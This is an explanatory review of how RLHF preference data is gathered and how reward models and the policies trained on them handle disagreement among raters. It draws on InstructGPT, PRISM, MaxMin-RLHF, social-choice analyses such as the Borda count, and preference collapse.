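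To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor label each comparison. The interface encouraged contractors to mark similar responses as tied, but OpenAI dropped the ties before training. A typical training pair therefore has a hard label based on one person's choice.

The prompts were narrow too. Most came from customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's Playground web page. For most of the project, customers had to join a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees, which tilted the group towards the company's own networks. More than 96% of the data was in English. Of the reward model's training prompts that contractors categorised, 7.7% asked for opinionated content and 1.1% for a moral judgement. The reward model was therefore trained on few examples of the questions on which people's values are most likely to differ.

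### What companies disclose now

Much less is public about the raters behind current models, and even open models lack a complete public record of their human preference data. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent public collections of human preferences used for models.

Some of the secrecy comes from contracts. According to Lambert, a data supplier's default terms often forbid the buyer to release the data. The buyer and supplier agree on long instructions covering priorities and awkward cases, and the data then arrive in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. The first weeks are for adjusting the task, and buyers expect to discard more of the early data. To know whose preferences a model had learned, an outsider would therefore need the instructions and the reasons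 for discarding data, as well as the raters' demographics.

Companies also collect preferences from their own users, by asking them to choose between two responses or by offering thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some companies train on this feedback, while others use it only to compare models. Users bring their own prompts and tastes, which adds variety to the data. But the feedback comes only from people who chose the product and were willing to click, and the responses they judge still usually come from one company's models.

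### PRISM: different people, asking their own questions

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) sought feedback that was broader in all three respects. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The UK and US samples roughly matched each country's census by age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 national studies so that regions with more Prolific workers would not dominate. The sample still leaned White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

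Participants first described themselves, their values and how they thought an AI system should behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, choosing their own prompts. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations on any topic, two on something that mattered to them, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four different models answered each opening prompt. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and received no guidelines on what made an answer good. In later turns, they compared two responses from the model they had rated highest. Those responses were more alike in style and content than the opening ones, and their scores were closer together, as one would expect if differences in taste are harder to see when the candidates are similar.

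People broadly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of such qualities between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They agreed much less on whether a model should reflect their own values, which they rated 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

Participants' backgrounds had some influence on what they asked about. Older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and participants from the United States asked about abortion more often than those from any other region. After adjusting for the type of conversation, 11% of the links between topics and personal characteristics were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Even so, people from different backgrounds mostly asked about overlapping topics. When the researchers grouped very similar prompts, 84% of the groups were at least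 as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. One group, made up of prompts about whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Individuals' preferences still differed when the prompts in a group were the same.

Kirk and colleagues then ranked the 21 models by how often each won comparisons. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did very well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US. These regional shifts are somewhat uncertain, because random samples of 100 people also reshuffled the top ten considerably. Length, formatting and refusals had detectable effects on scores, but these and similar features together explained only 6% of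 the variation.

In a final simulation, the researchers let different groups of Americans pick the model they rated highest, then checked how other groups had rated it. A model chosen by men alone tended to suit the representative US sample less well than one the sample chose itself. A model chosen by 100 white participants did slightly better for the population on average than one chosen by 100 representative participants, but worse for non-white people. Even the most popular model was chosen only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others. The groups were choosing among finished models, so these results don't show how large the effect would be if the same people had supplied the training data.

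The result for white participants illustrates why an average can mislead. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a starker hypothetical example in which 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second matches the overall figure of 50% but is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group. They argue that any claim to reflect human preferences should therefore state which population, country or subgroup it refers to. Checking such a claim requires knowing who gave each rating. PRISM links every rating to a participant's profile, but many preference datasets contain little or no information about their raters.

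### Why raters disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the material, the task or the people judging, and separates systematic variation from random variation. The second distinction matters more for a reward model, because a model that knows who is rating can learn that one rater always prefers short answers, but has nothing to learn from a rater who clicks at random.

The simplest cause of inconsistent ratings is error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a PRISM participant who gave the same response, which merely repeated the prompt, a score of 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. The participant had probably not read it carefully the second time. People also give answers when they have no opinion, as survey researchers have documented since the 1960s. For example, one participant rated the same reply to "Hello"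 at 10, 50 and 100.

Raters may also disagree because their instructions are ambiguous. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. All three may be careful and consistent and still choose different responses. Clearer instructions would remove some of this disagreement, but the developer would then be deciding which meaning counts.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines pairs of responses on which raters disagreed. The researchers read 100 such pairs from each of two preference datasets and sorted them by the cause of disagreement. Three of them then classified another 50 from each dataset to test the categories. Raters often differed over how long an answer should be, how to organise it, and what background and goals to assume in the reader. For some requests, the choice depended on personal taste. Raters also often disagreed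 about refusals, including cases where both responses refused and differed only in how they did so. Raters as a group tend to favour longer responses, but individuals often disagree about length, so a reward model that has learned only the group's tendency will mispredict many individuals' preferences.

Few of these causes of disagreement look like mistakes. Someone who wants a short answer and someone who wants a long one can both be right about what they want. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that several responses may be acceptable, and that how a developer combines the votes determines which of them the system still rates as good.

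Values are the hardest source of disagreement to separate from the others, because a person's judgement of harm may depend on moral views, experience or how the question is worded. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of harm ratings from American participants, methods that took account of the individual rater predicted ratings significantly better than methods that predicted a consensus. This is some evidence of real differences between people, because knowing who was rating would not have helped if the disagreement had been pure noise.

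It is uncertain how much disagreement is noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM where the same person rated nearly the same material twice, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. The responses were identical in only 65 of the 136, so some of the other differences may be reasonable. They examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were the same, and attributed 25 to the person having no real opinion. In another 14, people seemed to have formed their judgements on the spot. For instance, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could seem balanced or evasive.

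The classification relies heavily on the researchers' own view of which topics people can have opinions about. They attributed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk to a lack of opinion, because they could think of no stable preference that would explain them. The inconsistencies could also have arisen because PRISM participants usually saw a response next to others, and a bland greeting may deserve a lower score beside a charming one. Such instability affects scores more than it affects choices between two responses, and the paper's evidence consists entirely of scores.

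### What happens when developers remove inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of dropping the people who seem to produce the most noise in the ratings. They used *PluriHarms*, in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. For each person, they measured how widely scores varied across prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores varied as much within a theme as across random prompts, which they interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

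The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. The researchers simulated a small project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and labelling the prompt harmful if most scored it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

The 18.6% figure is uncertain. The appendix reports 17 reversed prompts with only the more consistent half of the raters and 11 with only the less consistent half, but doesn't explain how these counts give that percentage. The simulation also didn't test removing half the raters at random. When five people decide a close case, any change to the pool might reverse some labels. The 13-point difference is firmer evidence that the filter would make the labels stricter, not just cleaner.

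The ratio probably measures more than noise. Suppose two people score five prompts about explosives. One gives all five a 90. The other gives 10 to a question about the history of gunpowder and 95 to a request for bomb-making instructions. The second person's scores vary more within the theme, so their ratio will tend to be higher, even if they read every prompt closely. People who judge case by case may also be more permissive on average, because they give low scores to the harmless cases. Removing them would therefore exclude a point of view as well as noise.

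Age, politics, religion and other personal characteristics explained very little of the inconsistency, so this filter would probably not exclude a whole demographic group. But it could still exclude people who share a minority view and come from different demographic groups. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

Filtering raters by their agreement with researchers is riskier. In a hypothetical screening test of 100 items, 30 depend on values. Every careful candidate agrees with the researchers on 63 of the other 70. Of the 30 items that depend on values, candidates who share the researchers' values agree on 27, and those with different values agree on 3. The first group scores 90% and the second 66%, so a 75% cutoff removes everyone in the second group, though they were just as careful. The remaining raters agree with one another more, which makes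 the data look better.

Filtering individual labels can also remove minority views. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* discards errors but keeps real disagreement, which it defines as raters judging the responses differently while agreeing on which is better. For example, two raters might both call the chosen response good, while one calls the rejected response normal and the other calls it bad. If two people prefer opposite responses, their disagreement does not count as real under this definition.

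Asking the same person the same question twice is a fairer test, because someone with an unusual but settled preference will pass it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that this adds about $250 to a $5,000 project. The developer could then give less weight to unstable answers without excluding the person who gave them, since someone may be undecided about one subject but not another. Repeated items won't identify a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative. The developer would have to interview raters or compare how different groups apply the same criterion to find that kind of misunderstanding.

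## What does a single reward model do when people disagree?

An ordinary reward model receives a prompt and a response, but no information about who is rating. If two raters make opposite choices between the same two responses, the model can't predict both choices correctly. The loss function determines what compromise the model learns.

### Pooling averages the groups' probabilities

For any one pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the fraction $p$ of labels that favour response A, so with enough data a sufficiently flexible model predicts $p$. If the raters belong to groups, $p$ is a weighted average:

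$$p=\sum_u \eta_u\,p_u.$$

Here $\eta_u$ is group $u$'s share of the labels, and $p_u$ is the probability that a member of the group chooses A. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives this average as the target of ordinary reward-model training. Because the weights are shares of labels, a group that makes up half the public but supplies a tenth of the labels gets a weight of one tenth.

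Suppose 80% of raters choose response A with probability 0.9, and the other 20% choose it with probability 0.1. If everyone labels equally often, the pooled probability is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.05. A reward model that predicts this probability would be perfectly calibrated on held-out choices from the same pool, but its prediction would be 16 percentage points too low for the majority and 64 points too high for the minority.

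The single reward model averages the groups' probabilities, not their rewards. Reward models fitted to each group separately would have gaps of 2.2 and −2.2. The weighted average of those gaps is 1.32, which would give a probability of 79% instead of 74%.

With three or more responses, a single reward model usually can't match all the averages. Suppose the majority chooses B over a third response, C, with probability 0.9 and the minority does so with probability 0.1, the same probabilities as for A over B. If each group follows the Bradley–Terry model, the majority chooses A over C 98.8% of the time and the minority 1.2%, which gives a pooled figure of 79%. But the gaps between a reward model's scores have to add up, so gaps of 1.05 between A and B and between B and C would imply 89%. The pooled choices therefore fit the Bradley–Terry model poorly, even though each group's choices fit it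 perfectly.

If raters compare every pair equally often, the best single set of scores predicts a 69 to 31 split where the pool splits 74 to 26, and an 84 to 16 split where it splits 79 to 21. The model is then miscalibrated even for the pool as a whole. Chakraborty and colleagues assume in their derivation that a single model can match the pool's average preference on every pair. This holds for one pair, but not in general for larger sets.

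### How far each group is from the pooled model

Chakraborty and colleagues measure how much two groups differ by the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. For a single pair of responses, that is just the difference between the two probabilities, or 0.8 in the example. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Their Lemma 1 then gives a minimum distance between the weights $\phi^*$ that fit the pool and the weights $\phi_u^*$ that fit group $u$:

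$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

$D$ is an upper limit on the length of a response's feature vector. The distinctiveness $\epsilon$ is how much further group $u$ is from some reference group than any other group is. With only two groups, the reference is the other group, and $\epsilon$ is the distance between them.

The proof uses the fact that a small change in the weights changes a Bradley–Terry probability only slightly, so if the pooled probabilities are far from a group's own, the weights must be far apart too. In the example, $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ is $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ for the majority and $0.8\times0.8=0.64$ for the minority, which are the two errors in the pooled prediction. The bound grows with a group's distinctiveness and shrinks as its share of the labels rises.

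The proof defines the "minority" as the most distinctive group, whatever its size. With three or more groups, $\epsilon$ can be zero or negative for the other groups, and the lemma then gives no information about them.

Theorem 1 extends the result to the policy. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be the usual training objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, calculated with group $u$'s reward. The alignment gap for the group is $F_u(\pi_u^*)-F_u(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})$, where $\pi_u^*$ is the best policy for that group alone and $\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ is the best policy for the pooled reward. The theorem as printed is

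$$\text{alignment gap}\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}.$$

$\lambda_\psi$, the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, is close to zero when some combination of features barely varies between responses. $L_\pi$ is larger when the policy gives some responses very low probabilities, and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty.

The printed bound doesn't follow from the proof in the paper's appendix. The proof shows that the gap is at least a constant times $\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|^2$, then substitutes the bound from Lemma 1. Squaring that bound gives $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2/16D^2$, but the paper squares only the $4D$. Since $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ is at most 1, the printed bound is stronger than the proof supports. In the example, the correct factor is 0.41 instead of 0.64 for the minority, and 0.026 instead of 0.16 for the majority. $L_\pi$ should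 also be squared, for a similar reason. Another step replaces the difference between two policies' log-probabilities with the difference between their rewards, which leaves out the rescaling that makes each policy's probabilities sum to one.

The alignment gap is still positive whenever $\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ differs from the optimal policy $\pi_u^*$. For each prompt, the RLHF objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the optimal policy, so the gap is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_u^*)$ averaged over prompts. In the two-response example, with $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that produces A and B equally often, the gap is 0.10 for the majority and 1.16 for the minority.

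### Is it impossible to align one model with everyone?

Theorem 1, which Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward model, compares each group's outcome with that group's own ideal policy. In the example, the majority's ideal policy produces A 90% of the time and the minority's produces it 10% of the time. No single policy can match both, however it is trained. A policy that produces A and B equally often has a gap of 0.51 for each group, and the policy from max-min RLHF, the paper's proposed remedy, would also have gaps.

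The theorem is therefore better read as a result about serving conflicting groups with one policy. Pooling puts most of the loss on small and unusual groups. A system that could identify which group it was answering could close both gaps.

In one of the paper's experiments, a single reward model failed to satisfy a minority whose preference didn't conflict with the majority's. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. Labels representing 80% of raters favoured positive sentiment, and labels representing the other 20% favoured brevity. Each group was largely indifferent to what the other wanted. RLHF with a single reward model produced reviews that were very positive but longer than the minority wanted, although a review can easily be both positive and short.

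A rough calculation suggests why. Between two equally positive reviews, the majority chooses more or less at random and the minority chooses the shorter one, so about 60% of labels favour it. Between two reviews of equal length, about 90% of labels favour the more positive one. The corresponding reward gaps are 0.4 and 2.2. The pooled reward model does learn to prefer shorter reviews, but this preference is weak enough for a stronger one to outweigh it.

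### What happens to accuracy as one group grows

Chakraborty and colleagues also measured how well a single reward model predicts the choices of two groups of raters, both simulated by GPT-4. One group preferred answers that an elementary school pupil could understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers varied the ratio of the two groups in the training data.

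| Majority : minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average of the two | Average weighted by training ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

As the ratio of majority to minority went from 1:1 to 10:1, the reward model's accuracy fell from 0.704 to 0.42 for the minority and rose from 0.668 to 0.716 for the majority. At every uneven ratio, the model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance.

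Most of the fall in accuracy came between 1:1 and 2:1. That makes sense because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Where two groups hold opposite preferences equally firmly, the pooled preference matches that of whichever group supplies more than half the labels. A more lopsided ratio widens the reward gap, which affects the policy, but it doesn't change the ranking on those pairs.

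The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows what a developer would see when testing on data with the same mix of raters as the training set. It is nearly the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, so a developer using an ordinary held-out test would miss the problem. It shows up only when the results are broken down by group. The raters were simulated and given directly opposed instructions, so the experiment is better evidence of how the failure works than of how large it is with real people.

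### Training as a voting rule

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to the other candidates. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs, and a model that can give every response its own score. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that developers end up with this rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

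The proof starts from the minimum of the loss, where slightly raising or lowering one response's score leaves the loss essentially unchanged. This is true only if the response's predicted probability of winning, averaged over its rivals, equals the actual average. In the earlier example with three responses, the predictions of 69% and 84% for A were both wrong, but they had the same average as the true figures of 74% and 79%. A response's predicted average rises with its score, so the response with the highest average win rate gets the highest score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual averages to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players.

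The winner under Borda count can lose to another response in a direct vote. Suppose people compare a blunt, a balanced and an encouraging reply to someone who has shared a manuscript. From best to worst, 60% rank them blunt, balanced, encouraging, and 40% rank them balanced, encouraging, blunt. The blunt reply beats each of the others 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 0.6. The balanced reply gets 40% against the blunt one and 100% against the encouraging one, for a Borda count of 0.7. A reward model trained on these choices scores the balanced reply highest and predicts that 58% of people prefer it to the blunt one, although only 40% do.

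Whether that is a mistake depends on what the developer wants. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities. Here it selects the reply that nobody ranks last, which seems a reasonable choice for a system that serves everyone. The classic criticism is that it favours bland responses, since a distinctive one that some people love and others hate gets a mediocre average.

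The result depends on which other responses are in the comparison, and this is harder to defend. Without the encouraging reply, the blunt one wins 60 to 40. Near-duplicates have a similar effect, and language models generate many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Procaccia and others that adding a near-copy of one response can substantially change the scores that Bradley–Terry training gives to the rest. The proposed remedy gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but the developer then has to decide how to measure similarity.

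How a developer prepares the labels also changes the voting rule. If several raters judge each pair and only the majority decision goes into the training data, the reward model ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. In this case, keeping only the majority decision determines which reply the system favours, because the blunt reply wins both of its contests and so ranks first.

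Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that Borda count can give people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like the blunt reply pretended to prefer the encouraging one to the balanced one, the balanced reply's Borda count would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and the blunt reply would win. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to do this, but an organised group of users with access to feedback buttons might have more.

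### Comparisons don't record how much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the experience of most users but badly harms the students who depend on the money. Suppose, for illustration, that the information has a value of 10 to each of the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to everyone else. Mentioning the grant then has an average benefit of 1.2, but 80% of users would prefer the chatbot to leave it out.

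Borda count doesn't capture how strongly people prefer a response, because it averages each person's percentile ranking, and the most any one person can do for a response is rank it first. This isn't always a disadvantage, since, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, a system that gave full weight to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

A better way of fitting the reward model wouldn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues explain that very different populations can make identical choices. For example, raters will split evenly between two responses if none of them has a preference, or if half strongly prefer the first and half strongly prefer the second. One comparison per rater can't distinguish these cases, but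 under certain assumptions, two are enough to identify the different types of rater and how common each is.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang study how much this missing information can reduce people's average benefit. A policy's distortion is the best achievable average reward divided by the policy's own average reward, in the worst case among all populations that could have produced the observed choices. A distortion of 3 means people might be getting only a third of the benefit they could have had.

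Halpern and colleagues summarise the results for raters whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and who choose A over B with probability $\sigma\big(s\,(r_A-r_B)\big)$, so a larger $s$ means more decisive choices. For large $s$, a policy trained on a single Bradley–Terry reward without a KL penalty has a worst-case distortion of at least about $s$ and at most a constant multiple of $s^2$. No method that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee less than about $s/2$. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on pairwise contests without a scalar reward, reaches this limit.

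So at least part of the loss comes from the data, and using a single reward model makes the worst case about twice as bad as it needs to be, or worse. These figures are for the least favourable population, so they don't measure how much benefit the users of an ordinary chatbot are losing.

### Can a reward model overrule a unanimous preference?

When each response's score can be set independently, Borda count guarantees that a response everyone prefers to another will score higher. In practice, reward models must also score responses that nobody has rated, so they calculate scores from features that many responses share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that the guarantee can then fail.

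"Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" tests two axioms, or basic requirements for a voting rule. Pareto optimality requires the final ranking to place one response above another if every rater prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the final ranking to agree with the majority on every pair whenever a permitted reward function can produce such a ranking. The main theorem shows that when a reward model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a wide range of similar losses, can violate both axioms.

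Technical detail and warmth can stand in for the features in their proof. The majority likes both but cares much more about warmth, while the minority dislikes detail and is indifferent to warmth. Raters rank three replies. The first two are equally warm, but the first is more detailed. The third is less warm and less detailed than either. The majority ranks them in that order and the minority in reverse, so the raters split the same way on every pair. The best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, and a positive weight on detail with no weight on warmth produces that spacing.

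Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each reply. The third reply's copy has slightly less detail and slightly more warmth than the original. Everyone prefers this copy to the original, the majority for its extra warmth and the minority for its reduced detail. But the weights still depend almost entirely on the comparisons between very different replies, so the reward model rewards detail, gives warmth almost no weight, and scores the copy lower than the original.

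The failure requires groups that agree on a choice for opposite reasons, and it may be rare in practice. Ge and colleagues emphasise that their results are theoretical. Large reward models also adjust their features during training rather than keeping them fixed, although Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the failure to richer kinds of model. Violating the first axiom is more worrying than violating the second, because every standard voting rule satisfies the first in an ordinary election. A developer who prefers compromise candidates may accept violating the second, and a reward model that can score each response independently can also violate it, as the example of the blunt reply shows.

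A reward model can satisfy both axioms. Ge and colleagues' method fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that some weighted sum of features could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that wins the most majority contests. The method requires the majority's choice and any unanimous preference for every pair, which a developer would have to estimate from a sample. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model on synthetic and real preference data.

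### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning as a way to detect disagreement when the data don't identify the raters. Their reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the probability that A beats B is

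$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\tau_A^2+\tau_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model learns the spread from patterns across many comparisons. For example, a response that wins about half the time against both good and bad rivals must have a wide spread. This spread represents what the researchers call hidden context, meaning anything that influences raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input.

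They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They measured $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses, with the rest attributed to hidden context. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they combined the two without labeling the objective. A second version of the method, which predicts probabilities for a fixed set of scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively. Mixing the objectives clearly lowered $r^2$ in both versions, but the gap between the two unmixed datasets was also fairly large, so a developer couldn't conclude much from a single low value.

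The predicted spread can also make the reward more cautious. The researchers took pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful help, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. The second version did worse, at 32.1%, when it used average scores. When the researchers instead scored each response near the bottom of its predicted distribution, the rate fell to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. A harmful answer that scores well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness has a wide spread, so this change lowers its score the most. The study didn't use these reward models to train a policy.

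The hidden context in these experiments was a difference in instructions, and groups of people with different values may be harder to detect. The method also shows only that scores for a response vary, not who dislikes the response or whether the same people are dissatisfied each time. A developer who wants to protect a particular group would still need to identify its members or infer who belongs to it from people's choices.

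### When averaging is reasonable

Averaging is the right response to disagreement that is mostly noise. If everyone wants the same thing but sometimes misreads a response or clicks the wrong button, pooling many choices cancels the errors, while a separate reward model for each rater would learn that rater's mistakes. Ge and colleagues agree that the usual statistical approach suits raters making noisy estimates of a common truth. They object to using it when people have legitimate differences in values.

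Siththaranjan and colleagues make the defence precise by treating each person's score for a response as the population average plus a random deviation. If the deviations for different responses are independent and follow the same distribution, then Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average score, under a mild further condition that normally distributed deviations satisfy.

The ranking can be badly wrong when some responses attract more noise or disagreement than others. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each option a value between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their stated value to everyone. Those above 0.8 were worth double to half the population and nothing to the other half, so their average value was still the stated one. But an option valued at 0.9 beat each option below 0.8 only half the time, and its Borda count was just 0.5, the same as for an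 option valued at 0.4. An ordinary reward model learned scores that closely followed the Borda count.

The assumption that disagreement is noise is probably close enough to the truth for many prompts. Raters who disagree about whether a program runs or a date is correct are seldom expressing different values, and only a small share of InstructGPT's prompts asked for opinions or moral judgements. The assumption is less plausible for questions about harm, where the *PluriHarms* results suggest that some disagreement comes from stable differences between people.

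The pooled data often can't show which explanation is right. The 80/20 population at the start of this section produces a 74% preference for response A. So does a population in which 60% of raters choose A nine times out of ten and the other 40% click at random. Training towards A would harm nobody in the second population, since nobody there prefers B, but in the first it would give a fifth of the raters the response they usually reject. To tell the two apart, a developer needs several judgements from each rater and a record of who made them.

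## How does reinforcement learning magnify a majority preference?

In the earlier example, 80% of raters usually choose response A and 20% usually choose B, so a single reward model predicts that A will win 74% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then uses that reward model to train a policy, which may produce A much more than 74% of the time.

### From 74% to near-certainty

For two responses to the same prompt, the formula for the optimal policy becomes

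$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\;e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often. The reward gap is the logarithm of 0.74/0.26, so the trained policy's odds of producing A are 0.74/0.26 raised to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the policy reproduces the raters' 74% to 26% split. Setting $\beta=0.5$ squares the odds, and $\beta=0.1$ raises them to the tenth power. The table shows how often the policy produces the more popular response at three levels of support (own arithmetic).

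| Share of choices for A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 74% | 74% | 89% | 99.997% |

Without a KL penalty, the policy would produce A every time, even if only 51% of raters preferred it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to show why training needs something to counteract the reward.

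Doubling every reward gap has the same effect as halving $\beta$, because only their ratio enters the formula. Calibration therefore matters even when the ranking is right. An overconfident reward model might predict an 89% preference for A when the true figure is 74%, which doubles the reward gap. With $\beta=0.5$, the policy would then produce A 98.5% of the time instead of 89%. A developer could compensate with a larger $\beta$, but only if the model is equally overconfident everywhere.

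Developers often want magnification. If 74% of raters recognise the correct answer to a sum, the policy should give that answer nearly always, rather than 74% of the time. Magnification is a problem for prompts where the other 26% of choices express a different taste or value. The same $\beta$ applies to both kinds of prompt, and the reward gap doesn't distinguish between them.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

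The reference policy can also distort the result, even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. If the reference policy produces A only 10% of the time, the policy trained with $\beta=1$ produces A 24% of the time, although 74% of choices favour it. If the reference policy produces A 90% of the time, the trained policy produces it 96% of the time. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference policy almost never produces one of the two responses, so the trained policy almost never does either. They describe this as a threat to minority opinions, but the majority's preferred response can disappear in the same way.

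To see whether this happens in practice, they generated two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities. Under the reference policy, one response usually had nearly all the probability, while the reward model's predictions were spread more evenly. They suspect that length is partly responsible. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long responses have tiny probabilities. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about opinions, since people can word one opinion in many ways. A particular long recommendation of tea could be a billion times less likely than a short recommendation of coffee, even if the policy recommends tea half the time.

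Their remedy, preference-matching RLHF, replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. The optimal policy is now proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, so it produces A and B in the ratio 74 to 26 regardless of the reference policy. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other term depending on a response's probability achieves this, apart from additions that leave the optimum unchanged.

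The plain version of preference matching worked badly on real text. After training with it, OPT-1.3B, a smaller language model, produced gibberish, with a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. (Perplexity measures how unlikely the individual tokens are.) In standard RLHF, the reference policy keeps the probability of nonsense low. Without it, a meaningless string that scores 10 points below a sensible one is still about 1/22,000 as likely, and there are far more than 22,000 meaningless strings for every sensible one.

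Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only where the reference probability exceeds a threshold, and keep the usual KL term elsewhere. They tested thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. These presumably apply to single tokens, since whole responses almost never have probabilities that high. The proof, however, concerns complete responses.

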